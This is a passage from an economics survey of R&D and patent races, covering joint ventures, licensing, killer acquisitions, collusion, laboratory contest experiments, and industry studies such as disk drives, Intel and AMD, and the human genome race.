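The stage at which the authorities grant a patent also affects which firm wins. Judd, Schmedders and Yeltekin (2002), in *Optimal Rules for Patent Races*, point out that drug companies can patent a drug before showing that it works. They find that an early patent is best when firms have similar costs, because it avoids wasteful duplication. When costs differ, a longer race helps filter out the weaker firm. For example, a firm that works half as fast as its rival wins a third of one-step races but only 14% of five-step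 races, if both keep a constant pace.

A joint venture lets the firms set a moderate pace for the first step and avoid repeating each other's work, but they then always start the last step tied. With a prize of 60 and no discounting, an ordinary race is worth 18.1 to the two firms together, because whoever falls behind quits and leaves the other with a position worth 40. In a joint venture, their positions after the first step are worth only 33.8 in total. Completing the first step costs at least 20 on average, so the venture is worth at most 13.8.

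A joint venture can lower its members' profits even if it costs nothing to run. This happened in Grossman and Shapiro's simulations when fixed costs were large or the prize was small, and the follower would otherwise have quit.

The prospect of a later licence also changes how much effort firms make in the first step. In the original example, each firm would start with an effort of about 20 if the leader could keep the whole gain from licensing, and about 16 if the follower could. Firms may even want to promise at the outset never to license, although such a promise is hard to make binding.

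Katz (1986), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, concludes that industry-wide cooperation tends to benefit society when the members compete little in the product market, when research would leak between them anyway, and when they cooperate on basic research instead of development. But he also concludes that an agreement to share all patents without royalties lowers innovation.

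### Licences after the race

A firm that has won the race can also license the finished innovation, but its willingness to do so depends on how much competition the licence would create. Suppose an innovation would drive the rival out and give its owner a monopoly worth 100, while two firms that both had it would earn 35 each. Licensing would then cost the owner 65 in lost profit, more than the rival would pay for the licence. With a smaller innovation, the owner might earn 40 and the rival 25 without a licence, and 35 each with one, before any fee. The licence then raises their combined profit from 65 to 70, so a fee can leave both better off. *On the Licensing of Innovations* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) finds the same pattern, in which firms don't license major innovations but equally efficient firms tend to license minor ones.

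Licensing and imitation can also let the loser of a race gain from the discovery. *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation* (Katz and Shapiro, 1987) shows that standard predictions about who innovates may then fail. Industry leaders (firms with the stronger market position, which need not be closer to the discovery) tend to develop minor innovations, but they develop major ones only if imitation is difficult.

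### When the buyer ends the project

A company that already sells a competing product has more to gain from closing a rival's laboratory. Suppose an incumbent earns 100 from a drug. A start-up is developing a similar drug, which needs another 10 of spending and has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, each firm will earn 35.

The project is worth 7.5 to the start-up, but it lowers the incumbent's expected profit by 32.5. The incumbent can therefore offer the start-up far more than the project is worth to it. After buying the project, the incumbent would continue it only if the second drug would add more to its earnings, on average, than the 10 it costs to continue. If owning both drugs raised its earnings from 100 to 110, continuing would bring in only 5 on average, so the incumbent would end the project. If owning both raised earnings to 130, it would continue.

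In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) name the practice of buying a competitor's project to stop its development, and look for it among 16,015 drug projects begun between 1989 and 2010. Their leading example is Questcor, which had a US monopoly on a type of hormone drug used to treat infantile spasms. In 2013 it bought the US rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it.

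Companies rarely announce that they bought a project to end it, so Cunningham and colleagues compared purchases that overlapped with the buyer's own work to those that didn't. A purchase overlapped if the buyer already had a drug or project for the same disease that worked in the same way. Almost a quarter of the acquired projects overlapped. The researchers followed each project before and after the sale, and counted a year as active if it contained any recorded development step.

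After the sale, overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely than other acquired projects to show activity in a given year. The two groups had developed at similar rates beforehand. The drop came mainly from projects that stopped for good. It was larger when the start-up had only one drug, so buyers were not simply choosing the best of several.

Other results suggest that buyers wanted to avoid competition. The fall appeared in markets with few existing drugs but not in crowded ones, and it was smaller when the buyer's own patent was about to expire. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the value at which US authorities review a purchase in advance. Among all deals just below that value, companies ended 95% of the projects and launched 2%, compared with 83% and 9% just above it.

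Buyers that ended projects do not seem to have bought the start-ups for their technology or staff. The buyers' later drugs were no more chemically similar to the acquired ones than their earlier drugs had been, and only 22% of the start-ups' inventors went on to work for the buyer.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions were killer acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year. They assume that the remaining overlapping projects would have continued at the same rate as projects without overlap or projects that nobody bought. That assumption may not hold, because a company with two similar drugs may drop one to avoid duplicate work even if it bought the second intending to develop it. The evidence that overlap reduces development is therefore stronger than the estimate of how often buyers planned from the start to drop the project. If overlapping projects had continued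 as often as unacquired ones, the industry would have developed about 4% more projects.

Most of these buyers were protecting profits from an existing product. In a race for something nobody sells yet, a leader has no such profits, and in the worked example it would do better to keep the follower's laboratory open.

### Whether joint ventures help firms fix prices

Rivals that meet to discuss research can also discuss prices. Sovinsky (2022), in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, tests for this using a 1993 US Justice Department policy that made it easier for the first member of a price-fixing group to confess and escape prosecution. The policy made price-fixing riskier but did not change the research benefits of a joint venture. If firms joined ventures only for the research, the policy should not have affected their decisions to join.

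The average probability of joining a venture fell by 41% among computer and semiconductor makers, 34% among telecommunications firms and 33% among oil refiners, even though Congress extended legal protection to joint production that year, which should have encouraged more ventures. The fall suggests that some firms joined ventures partly for the chance to collude. It does not show how many ventures raised prices, and its size is uncertain, with estimates for computer and semiconductor makers ranging from 21% to 90%.

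Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010), in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, use market shares to test whether research joint ventures help their members collude. If a venture lowers its members' costs, they should gain market share. If it helps them collude, they should lose share to outsiders as they restrict sales to raise prices.

| Type of venture or network | Change in a member's market share over three years |
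|---|---|
| Venture without direct competitors | +3.4 percentage points |
| Venture with direct competitors, on average | No significant change |
| Large network of direct competitors | −2.8 percentage points |

A firm's network here includes every competitor it meets through any of its ventures. Duso and colleagues estimate that a firm begins to lose market share once its network connects it to more than about 18% of its direct competitors. Members of large networks without direct competitors gained market share, so the difficulty of managing a large network is a less likely explanation for the losses.

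Both studies find signs of collusion, using different evidence, but neither suggests that every joint venture is a cover for it. The results of Duso and colleagues imply that a small venture, or one between firms that sell different things, is much less suspect than one that links a large part of an industry.

### What prevents a deal

Antitrust law is most likely to block a deal when there are few serious competitors. Under US guidelines that Sovinsky describes, authorities rarely challenge a research venture if at least three independent rivals have comparable research efforts. A venture between two firms far ahead of everyone else would not meet this test. Since 1984, firms that register a research venture have had some protection, including lower damages if they lose a lawsuit, but they have no general permission to stop competing.

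Purchases can face the same objection. In 2009 Thoratec, the only US seller of a type of heart pump, tried to buy its potential competitor HeartWare for $282 million, and the Federal Trade Commission opposed the deal. *Killer Acquisitions and Beyond* (Letina, 2024) notes, however, that authorities hardly ever challenge the purchase of a start-up, and that academics and practitioners have criticized this leniency.

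Even a legal deal may fail because the firms cannot agree on what the leader's knowledge is worth. In the worked race, both firms know that the leader has completed the first step, so they can calculate that a licence fee should lie between 18 and 25. In practice, a follower may want to see a secret result before paying for it, but it has less reason to pay once it has seen it. Judd and colleagues add that most research firms work on several products and may avoid cooperating for fear of revealing other secrets.

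A buyout also has to keep the race from starting again. In the worked example, closing the follower's laboratory leaves a vacant position worth 1.5. If a new firm could enter for less than that, it would take the follower's place and the leader would gain nothing from the buyout.

The hope of a buyout can attract new firms. Gans and Stern (2000), in *Incumbency and R&D Incentives*, model entrants that can license their innovation to the incumbent or sell themselves to it. In the drug example, suppose the start-up must spend 15 to begin its project, which is then worth only 7.5. It would not begin if it had to develop the drug alone. If it expected the incumbent to buy it for 20, the midpoint of the prices both would accept, it would begin and make a profit of 5. After five such purchases, the incumbent would have spent its whole profit of 100.

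Cunningham and colleagues point out that the prospect of a sale may lead to more research only if sellers receive more than their projects are worth on their own. In that case, it may also encourage start-ups to develop close copies of existing drugs, because incumbents will pay most to stop those projects.

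## Testing the predictions in laboratory experiments

In a laboratory race, researchers set the prize, the cost of effort and each player's starting position, so they know what the theory predicts. The players are usually students, who exert effort by spending tokens they could otherwise exchange for money.

### Whether the leader tries harder

Daniel Zizzo (2002) tested the multi-stage race of Harris and Vickers, in which the leader should try harder than the follower. Two players competed in rounds, and the first to win ten won the race. Leaders invested no more than followers, except when the follower was far behind. The theory also predicts that a widening gap leaves the leader close to a monopoly, but this did not happen. Tied players invested more near the finish, but players generally invested more as they progressed, so this may have had little to do with being tied.

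Zizzo's players also had a limited budget for the whole race, so they had to decide how to ration it as well as how to respond to their position. *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments* (Mago, Sheremeta and Yates, 2012) set no such limit. In it, 108 students each played 20 contests against randomly chosen opponents. Each round was a lottery contest, and the first player to win two rounds won the contest. In the simplest version, the winner got 100 and the loser nothing, as in the earlier example based on Konrad's survey.

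| | Predicted spending | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| Each player in the opening round | 16.4 | 22.2 |
| Leader in the second round | 14.1 | 28.5 |
| Follower in the second round | 4.7 | 23.5 |
| Each player in the deciding round | 25.0 | 32.5 |

The leader spent only 21% more than the follower, while the theory predicts three times as much. Followers slightly raised their spending after losing the opening round, although the theory predicts a cut of more than two-thirds. The leader won the second round 61% of the time, against a prediction of 75%.

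A leader might try harder because it has more at stake or because winning has made it more confident. To separate these explanations, Mago and colleagues ran a version of the contest in which luck counted for more and each round carried its own prize of 25. They chose these values so that the leader and the follower would each have 75 at stake in the second round. The two spent almost the same amount, 24.4 and 23.3. In the deciding round, where the stakes are always equal, the player who had just won spent no more than the one who had just lost. Leaders therefore seem to try harder because they have more at stake.

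Confidence may matter more when players have to perform a task instead of buying a chance of winning. Descamps, Ke and Page (2022) used such a task in a best-of-three contest and found that an early win could itself improve later performance. A research team may similarly learn from an early result that it is better than it thought.

### How far behind a follower gives up

Kassab and Xie tested whether a small lead makes the follower quit, using a race based on the work of Fudenberg and colleagues, with no luck involved. The 94 participants each played ten races, with a new opponent every time. The first player to reach 16 points won 20 tokens, worth 5 Canadian dollars. In each round, a player could stay put for free, advance one point for 0.2 tokens or sprint two points for 0.8. If both players invested, each gained an extra point, to represent what firms learn from each other's research.

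In theory, both players invest heavily when they are tied. Once one is two or more points ahead, the follower quits and the leader continues with a lower investment.

| Gap in points | Follower invests nothing | Follower sprints | Leader sprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for any gap of 2 or more | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 21% | 61% | 73% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 44% |
| 4 | 53% | 31% | 51% |

Followers gave up, but later than predicted. When they were five or more points behind, they invested nothing 94% of the time. Leaders at smaller gaps had good reason to sprint, because a follower who hasn't quit can sprint and gain a point every round on a leader at the cheap pace. But persistent followers rarely won, since players who started ahead won about 95% of their races.

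In the longer races, average effort on a scale from 0 to 2 was 1.65 for tied players, 1.47 for leaders and 0.84 for followers, which is the order the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that effort depends only on the gap between players, not on the distance to the finish, but players tried somewhat harder in races that started closer to the finish.

Followers gave up more readily with experience. Their average effort fell from 1.10 to 0.95 in sessions that began with long races and from 0.97 to 0.59 in sessions that began with short ones. Because effort fell in both orders, the change in race length cannot fully explain the decline.

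Players also invested more after a round in which both had invested. Kassab and Xie interpret this as encouragement from shared knowledge. It could equally be habit, because a player who invested in one round may be more likely to invest in the next.

Followers' persistence made unequal races more wasteful than predicted. In long races that began with a gap of two points, the players lost 20% of the joint profit they could have earned, although the theory predicts none. In long races that began level, they lost 27%, less than the predicted 38%, partly because one player often pulled ahead and the contest became less intense.

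Level rivals therefore have the most to gain from an agreement not to race. In a 2005 experiment by Silipo, which Kassab and Xie summarize, players could cooperate on research. Those who started level were initially more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish.

### Long contests and small mistakes

Followers also persist in a tug-of-war. Konrad and Kovenock predict that two equal players will spend heavily in the first round and nothing after that. *The tug-of-war in the laboratory* (Deck and Sheremeta, 2018) found that players often spent less than predicted in the first round and more than predicted afterwards. Spending tended to rise the longer the contest lasted.

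Players also reacted more to some obstacles than to others that should have had the same effect. In the earlier example, with a prize of 100, a required lead of two and a discount factor of 90%, each player should spend 40.5 on average in the first round. Three different changes would each lower this to about 36.5:

- raising the required lead to three;
- cutting the prize to 90;
- lowering the discount factor to about 85%.

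In the experiment, a longer required lead reduced spending more than a smaller prize or greater impatience did, although the theory predicted equal reductions. One possible reason is that players can easily see that they need another win, while the effect of discounting takes some calculation.

Breitmoser and colleagues studied races with no fixed end and many prizes. Small changes affected the players' behavior much less than the theory predicts. In most versions, one player took a lasting lead, and investment was highest when the rivals were close.

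Breitmoser and his co-authors explained most of this behavior by allowing for mistakes. In a *quantal response* model, players choose better options more often than worse ones. In a common version, the odds of choosing one option over another are e^(*λd*), where *d* is how much more the first option is worth and *λ* measures how carefully the player chooses.

Suppose *λ* is 1 and a follower would lose 1 by continuing. In the model, the follower continues 27% of the time, whereas a player who never made mistakes would always quit. If the loss were 3, the follower would continue only 5% of the time. Followers therefore drop out gradually as the gap grows, instead of all at once. The model also explains why small changes have small effects. If lower costs turned the loss of 1 into a gain of 1, the follower would continue 73% of the time instead of 27%, while a player who never made mistakes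 would switch from always quitting to always continuing.

### How tougher competition changes effort

Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, tested the predictions that, in step-by-step innovation, tougher competition makes level firms try harder and followers try less hard.

In each period of the game, the leader earned 200 points and the follower earned nothing. Players who were level earned 100 points each under mild competition and nothing under tough competition. One player at a time could buy a chance *n* of moving up a step, at a cost of 600*n*² points. To represent copying, a follower's chance was raised by 30 percentage points at no extra cost.

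The first experiment had 86 subjects, and the game ended at a random point. The researchers randomly assigned starting positions and compared choices in the first period, so a difference in effort could not be due to weaker players tending to fall behind.

| Chance that the game ends after each period | Effect of tough competition on level players' investment | Effect on followers' investment |
|---|---|---|
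| 10% | +35% | −20% |
| 80% | +28% | −42% |

Both predictions held. Followers cut back less when the game was likely to continue, because drawing level would then give them time to take the lead. For the same reason, level players should respond more strongly in a long game. The difference was in the predicted direction but not statistically significant.

In the second experiment, 118 subjects played for 50 periods. Tough competition reduced the share of time players were level by about 10 percentage points. It still sped up innovation overall, and the more advanced player in each pair reached an average of 13.5 steps instead of 11.7.

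The predicted amounts of investment were much less accurate than the predicted directions. When competition is tough and the game has an 80% chance of ending after the current period, a follower should invest nothing, because drawing level would earn it nothing now and only about 2 points on average later. Followers nevertheless spent about 13.5 points on a roughly 15% chance of drawing level, for an expected gain of about 0.3 points.

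### Why players spend too much

In the simplest contest that Mago and colleagues ran, each player should have made an average profit of 18. Instead, players on average spent 60.8 for a 50% chance of winning 100 and lost 10.9. Spending fell with practice but was still too high in the last five of the 20 contests.

Some people enjoy winning for its own sake. In an earlier experiment by Sheremeta, about half the subjects paid to compete for a prize of zero. If winning were worth an extra *w* to each player, spending in the deciding round would be (100 + *w*)/4. Subjects actually spent 32.5, which implies that *w* is about 30. A similar calculation for a version with an added prize of 25 per round gives 32, which is close. But in the version where luck counted for more, *w* would have to be 123. A taste for winning therefore cannot explain all the overspending unless people enjoy winning about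 four times as much when luck plays a larger part.

Other players may care more about beating their opponent than about their own profit. In a single lottery contest between two people, this would double spending, from the profit-maximizing 25 to 50 in the deciding round. Actual spending lies between the two.

Mistakes also cost players little. Against an opponent who spends 32.5 in the deciding round, the best response is to spend 24.5, which gives an expected profit of 18.5, compared with 17.5 from also spending 32.5. The difference was worth 4 cents, and the researchers paid players for only two of the 20 contests. Players could also spend anything from 0 to 100, which left much more room for mistakes above the best response than below it.

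Sunk costs may also keep players spending, because they don't want to waste what they have already spent, even though they can't recover it. Mago and colleagues found that players who had spent more in the first two rounds also spent more in the third. This is weak evidence of a sunk-cost effect, because some people spend heavily in every round. Average spending per contest ranged from 11.3 for one player to 127.9 for another, when everyone should have spent 32. Players who took fewer risks in a separate lottery task tended to spend less.

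The cause of the overspending affects how far it is likely to carry over to firms. Managers with millions at stake have more reason to check their calculations than students with a few cents at stake. But managers may like winning just as much, and a founder who has spent years trying to beat a particular rival may like it more.

### What students can show about firms

Laboratory races can test whether people respond to their position when all other conditions match the model. The evidence fairly consistently shows that people compete hardest when the race is close and try less when they are far behind. It does not support the prediction that a follower will quit as soon as its expected profit turns negative. A leader that relies on this prediction to decide how much of its lead it can safely give up may therefore face a rival that is still competing.

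Firms may be quicker to quit than students. A player who gave up in Kassab and Xie's races had to wait for the other pairs to finish before starting again, and had little else to do in the meantime. A firm, by contrast, can move its researchers to another project, and its investors can cut off its money. Firms also usually decide in groups, and Sheremeta and Zhang found in 2010 that groups bid less than individuals in contests.

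The players also knew much more about their rivals than firms do. Kassab and Xie showed each player the opponent's past choices, costs and exact position before every round. Even with this information, followers two points behind usually sprinted. A firm that has to guess its rival's position can more easily believe that it can still win, which could make it persist longer.

These experiments also cannot show which model fits a given industry. In the best-of-three contests, for example, a token gave a player the same chance of winning a round regardless of the player's earlier wins. The results therefore provide little evidence about Doraszelski's prediction that a leader will ease off because its past research still helps it.

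Subjects also had more practice than a firm may get. Followers came closer to the predictions over ten races in about two hours, with a new opponent and a fresh start each time. A firm may enter only one race of a given kind, and it may have spent the money by the time it learns that it should have quit.

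## Testing the predictions in real industries

Researchers studying a real industry, unlike those running laboratory experiments, have to infer which firm was ahead, how hard each firm was trying and whether either was reacting to the other.

A firm's position in a race is sometimes easy to measure, such as by the speed of its chip. Effort is harder to measure because firms usually publish research budgets for the whole company, not for a single race. Many studies count new products or patents instead. These measure results rather than effort, and a follower that can copy the leader may improve faster while spending less.

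A test also has to distinguish firms reacting to each other from firms reacting to the same opportunity. Suppose a new instrument makes research more productive, and two firms both triple their yearly spending. Their budgets would rise together even if neither firm knew the other existed.

### Disk drives

The disk drive industry suits such tests because engineers can measure progress directly and the leading makers have changed several times. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found that firms behind the leader innovated more, even after allowing for technological opportunity, shortages of finance and turnover among firms. This fits Reinganum's argument that a new product is worth less to a firm whose existing profits it would replace.

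The pattern was weaker when firms made drives for their own use or when there were many entrants. Firms have less reason to watch a particular rival in both situations, which suggests that rivalry helps explain the pattern. But a firm that has just released the best drive on the market may have little left to release, which would make leaders look slow for a reason unrelated to rivalry.

Mitsuru Igami measured the replacement effect more directly by studying the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. New entrants were much more likely to adopt the smaller format than incumbents were. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, describe how Igami used an estimated model to find out why. Splitting each incumbent into two independent firms, one with the old product and one free to adopt the new one, closed 57% of the gap. (An earlier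 draft, Igami (2013), put the share at 51% or more.)

Incumbents also had a reason to adopt the new format early, since doing so could deter entrants. When Igami removed this motive from the model, 38% fewer incumbents adopted the format. Gilbert and Newbery's preemption motive and Reinganum's replacement effect therefore both influenced incumbents, but the replacement effect was stronger. Incumbents were slow to adopt even though adoption cost them less than it cost entrants.

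Within a format, by contrast, leadership persists once a generation of drives is mature. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* uses data from 1977 to 1997 and finds support for a model in which small firms sell their own products when they pioneer a new generation, but license their improvements to others once it is mature.

Later data also look more like increasing dominance. Wu (2011), in *Innovation Incentives and Competition in the Hard Disk Drive Industry*, compared makers whose largest drive was above the median capacity with those below it. Between 2005 and 2010, the leaders improved more in the next quarter in all seven product markets. In desktop drives, they added 124 gigabytes on average, against 99 for the others. This is weak evidence, because the same percentage improvement adds more gigabytes to a bigger drive, and the results varied widely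 from quarter to quarter.

The followers did eventually leave. The number of drive makers fell from ten at the turn of the century to three by 2011, and industry experts told Wu that the firms that left had been technological laggards. Quantum, IBM, Maxtor and Fujitsu all sold their drive businesses to competitors. Their exits were spread over most of a decade, whereas ε-preemption predicts that followers drop out immediately.

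### Intel and AMD

Economists also cite *Racing behavior* (Khanna, 1995), a study of high-end computers, as evidence that the firm behind sometimes tries harder. *Technological Evolution, System Architecture and the Obsolescence of Firm Capabilities* (Iansiti and Khanna, 1995), a related history of mainframes, suggests why a follower in that industry might persist. Iansiti and Khanna found that components changed abruptly even though customers saw steady improvement. These changes often made a firm's existing skills obsolete, so a lead could disappear suddenly.

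Goettler and Gordon's *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011) is the most detailed study of a leader and a follower. It covers personal computer processors from 1993 to 2004, when Intel and AMD made 95% of sales. Processor speed tests show each firm's position in every quarter. Intel was usually ahead, and its lead grew after it released the Pentium. AMD narrowed the gap in 1997 and caught up in 2000.

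Whether AMD tried harder than Intel depends on how one measures effort. AMD spent a larger share of its revenue on R&D, 20% against Intel's 11%, but only about a quarter as much money as Intel. It could keep up partly because the two firms licensed many of their technologies to each other. AMD did not lead the market even while its chips were faster. Its share of sales never rose above 22%, and Goettler and Gordon estimate that buyers would pay $194 more for an Intel chip of the same quality.

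Nobody has seen Intel without AMD, so Goettler and Gordon built a *structural model*. In such a model, researchers describe how firms and buyers make decisions, estimate the unknown quantities from data, and then simulate conditions that never occurred. Here each firm sets a price and a research budget every quarter, and each buyer decides whether a new chip is enough of an improvement on the old one. A firm that spends *x* million dollars on research has a chance of

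*ax* / (1 + *ax*)

of making its chip 20% faster. For Intel at the frontier, *a* is 0.001. A firm that is *n* steps of 20% behind has its *a* multiplied by 3.94√*n*, because it can learn from the leader.

If Intel spent $500 million in a quarter, its chance of an improvement would be 33% at the frontier, 66% from one step behind and 74% from two steps behind. From one step behind, it could match the 33% chance at the frontier by spending only $127 million. A follower can therefore make faster progress with less effort, and someone who judged effort by counting new products would wrongly conclude that the follower was trying harder.

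Goettler and Gordon chose seven such quantities so that the simulated industry resembled the real one in 15 respects, including prices, market shares and how often each firm improved its chips. They then changed the competitors in the simulation.

| | Share of quarters in which the best chip improves | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 59.9% | $194 |
| Intel alone | 62.4% | $297 |
| Two firms like Intel | 50.1% | $147 |
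| Two firms like Intel, unable to learn from each other | 43.8% | $158 |

Innovation would have been 4.2% faster without AMD, and research spending would have doubled to about $1.7 billion a quarter. Higher prices would still have left buyers worse off by $12 billion a year.

### Why a monopolist would keep innovating

Processors hardly wear out. By 2004, 82% of computer purchases replaced an older machine, so most buyers already owned a chip that still worked. A monopolist therefore competes with the processors it has already sold, and it would soon run out of customers if it stopped improving its product.

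Two rival firms also need people to upgrade, but they earn less from each upgrade than a monopolist would. In the simulations, a chip costs about $44 to make, and each sale brings in about $150 above that cost with AMD in the market and about $250 without it. An improvement that persuades a million people to upgrade is therefore worth about $150 million with AMD and $250 million without it.

This result depends on most sales being replacements. If enough first-time buyers kept arriving, a monopolist could sell to them without improving its chip, and two firms would innovate faster than one. Two firms would also innovate faster than one if buyers cared more about quality and less about price, or if firms set prices without considering that a sale today means one fewer customer next year.

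The results also depend on how easily the follower can learn from the leader. In the simulations where neither firm can learn from the other, both compete hard at first to become the lasting leader. A follower that falls seven steps behind, with a chip less than a third as fast as the leader's, stops innovating, and the leader then slows down too. With learning at the estimated level, the follower never gives up, but neither firm competes as hard for the lead because losing it is only temporary. Being ahead is worth about $75 billion more than being behind with this level of learning, compared with over $300 billion without any.

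Innovation is fastest when learning is moderately strong. When learning is at 40% of its estimated strength, the follower stays in the race and a lead still lasts long enough to be worth winning. Two firms then innovate 11% faster than a monopolist.

The 4.2% figure is less certain than its precision implies. A formal statistical test rejects the model behind it, though such tests usually reject simplified models. The figure also rests on estimates of costs and preferences, not on any change in the number of firms. The finding that prices would rise is easier to believe than the small change in innovation. The reasoning about durable goods may be more useful than either finding, because forecasters can use it to consider whether a leader's customers already own something good enough.

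### Competition and innovation across industries

In 2005 Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and others tested the theory of step-by-step innovation across British industries. They measured competition by profit margins, and innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. To isolate the effect of competition, they used policy changes that had made some industries more competitive. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, a pattern known as the *inverted U*.

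Their explanation is that tougher competition spurs level firms to innovate but discourages followers, as in Aghion's earlier model. Where competition is mild, firms are usually level, so more competition speeds up innovation. Where it is already fierce, most industries have a leader and a follower, so more competition slows innovation.

Goettler and Gordon question how widely this explanation applies. In their model of processors, tougher competition makes both followers and firms that are level with each other innovate more. When they change the product to one that buyers use up at once, followers innovate less, as Aghion and his co-authors predict. The inverted U still does not appear, because leaders innovate more, whereas leaders in the 2005 model by Aghion and his co-authors never innovate.

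They also show that differences in how easily firms in each industry learn from each other could alone produce the inverted U instead. As learning gets harder, profit margins rise steadily, while innovation rises and then drops sharply once the follower gives up.

A more general problem, according to Aguirregabiria and colleagues, is that the number and size of firms in an industry partly result from past innovation. For this reason, specialists in industrial competition have long distrusted comparisons across industries and prefer to model one industry at a time. But those models give different results. In one that Aguirregabiria and colleagues describe, an additional car maker would reduce innovation, especially if it made high-quality cars. In supercomputers, according to a study that Wu summarizes, more rivals at first increase innovation by both leaders and laggards, but later reduce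 it.

### Whether drug companies follow their rivals' budgets

If firms are racing, one might expect a rise in one firm's research spending to affect its rivals' spending. Cockburn and Henderson (1994) looked for this effect in *Racing to Invest?*, using ten large drug companies' internal records of spending on each research program. After they used these records to control for events that affected every company, such as a scientific advance, the companies' investments were only weakly correlated.

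They also found that a company's research was more productive when its rivals' research was going well, whereas in a winner-take-all race a rival's success should leave less to discover. The companies seemed to learn from each other's results, and Krieger later found the same when drug trials failed.

Companies may react to each other even when the correlation between their efforts is weak. In Grossman and Shapiro's worked example, the firms' efforts move in opposite directions when one takes the lead and in the same direction when the follower draws level. An average over many such races could show almost no correlation, even though the firms react to every change in position.

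Cockburn and Henderson likewise say that their results do not rule out strategic behavior. The results do count against the simplest picture of an arms race, in which each company matches every increase in its rivals' spending. Testing the models of leaders and followers would require data on who was ahead in each program as well as what each company spent.

### What happens to firms that lose patent races

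Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed for a patent on the telephone on 14 February 1876. Such races are usually hard to find because a patent record names the winner but not the other competitors. In *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, Thompson and Kuhn (2017) identified the losers from US patent office records.

The patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months. If a second firm applies for the same invention during that time, it cannot know that it has lost. An examiner later rejects its overlapping claims, citing the earlier application. Thompson and Kuhn searched the text of 4.2 million documents for such rejections. In one case, Cardiac Pacemakers applied in April 2005 for a patent on a way of identifying events in the heart, and Pacesetter applied eight months later. Both received patents, but the examiner rejected some of Pacesetter's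 claims.

By this measure, 10% to 11% of patents were part of a race. The share was 16% in computers and 5% in biotechnology.

Most losers still received a patent, though a narrower one. Only 33% abandoned their applications, compared with about 12% of winners. Suppose a full patent is worth 100 and a narrowed one is worth 50. If every application that a firm doesn't abandon succeeds, winning is worth 88 on average and losing is worth about 34. The prize spread is then about 54, rather than the 88 it would be if losers got nothing.

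To measure the effect of winning, Thompson and Kuhn compared firms that had applied for patents within six months of each other, when small accidents might have decided who was first. Winners were 11% more likely to do related research afterwards and did 14% more of it. The winners' later work was also closer to the original patent than the losers' was, which suggests that losers were looking for ways around it. The structural biologists who lost a race before finishing changed direction in a similar way.

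Winning a single race had no detectable effect on a company's total R&D spending or profits. The largest companies run many races at once and win about as many as they lose, so a reaction to any one race is hard to detect in their annual reports.

Thompson and Kuhn take the number of close finishes as evidence against models in which a small lead makes the follower quit, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Their method cannot detect a race in which the follower gave up early, so it can't show how often that happens. Many of the firms it does detect may not have known they had a rival, so being behind would not have made them quit.

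### Contests in which everyone can see the ranking

Online contests solve part of this problem because they record each contestant's position and every attempt to improve it. On Kaggle, a website for prediction contests, teams submit predictions and a public ranking immediately shows each team's score. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2020) studied 57 contests with an average of 894 teams and an average prize of about $30,000.

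A public ranking could either discourage a contestant or show that another attempt is worthwhile. Suppose the prize is 100, and the leading score is equally likely to be low or high. One more attempt has a 30% chance of beating a low score and a 2% chance of beating a high one. A contestant who can see the ranking will pay up to 30 for an attempt if the leading score is low and up to 2 if it is high. A contestant who can't see the ranking will pay up to 16 in either case, because the average chance of success is 16%.

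| Cost of an attempt | Without a ranking | With a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Always tries | Tries only if the leading score is low |
| 20 | Never tries | Tries only if the leading score is low |

The ranking reduces effort when attempts cost little and raises it when they cost a lot. Lemus and Marshall estimated a model of the Kaggle contests and found that the ranking increased the number of submissions by 21% on average, mostly from the stronger contestants. As in the example, the increase was larger when submissions were costly relative to the prize. It was also larger when the strongest contestants' scores varied widely, because the lead then changed more often.

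They checked the result by running 44 student contests and randomly choosing half to have a ranking. The ranking again increased submissions and improved the best score. But *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2025) shows that in contests with a fixed deadline, a ranking can reduce both effort and the expected quality of the winning result.

In Lemus and Marshall (2025), *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, contestants become less likely to submit as the leading score rises. They also hold back early on, because a rival may overtake them before the deadline. Giving part of the prize to an interim leader, or to the first team to reach a set score, makes them less likely to hold back. Lemus and Marshall estimate that a well-chosen split could achieve the same results as a single final prize with about half the money. In an experiment with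 students, giving 30% of the prize to the first team to reach a set score and 70% to the final leader also worked better than a single final prize.

*Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments* examined 755 software contests with 2,775 randomly assigned contestants, so stronger fields were not simply the result of more attractive problems. Most contestants did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. A forecast based on the average contestant would therefore be wrong about the few who are likely to win.

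### The race for the human genome

Celera's challenge to the Human Genome Project shows how a leader can react when a serious follower appears. The project began in 1990. In May 1998, the biologist Craig Venter announced that Celera, a new company, would sequence the genome in three years. Within days the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that was one of the project's main funders, roughly doubled its support for sequencing.

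That autumn the project brought its finishing date forward by two years and promised a rough draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999 it brought the draft forward again, to the spring of 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the project finished its full version in April 2003.

Rivalry may not explain all of this. Both sides were starting to use a faster sequencing machine, made by a sister company of Celera, and the project might have changed its plans even without a rival. But the machine does not explain why the Wellcome Trust acted within days of Venter's announcement. The project also decided to produce a rough draft before a finished sequence, which made more sense if it feared that Celera would be first.

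Celera could enter eight years late because it did not have to repeat the project's work. It used a faster method that many scientists had considered too risky for a genome of this size. It could also draw on the data that the public laboratories released every day, so the leader's openness helped the follower. Celera restricted the use of its own data for two years at most, but research that Wu summarizes found that this reduced later work on the genes concerned.

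### Where followers fought back and where they gave up

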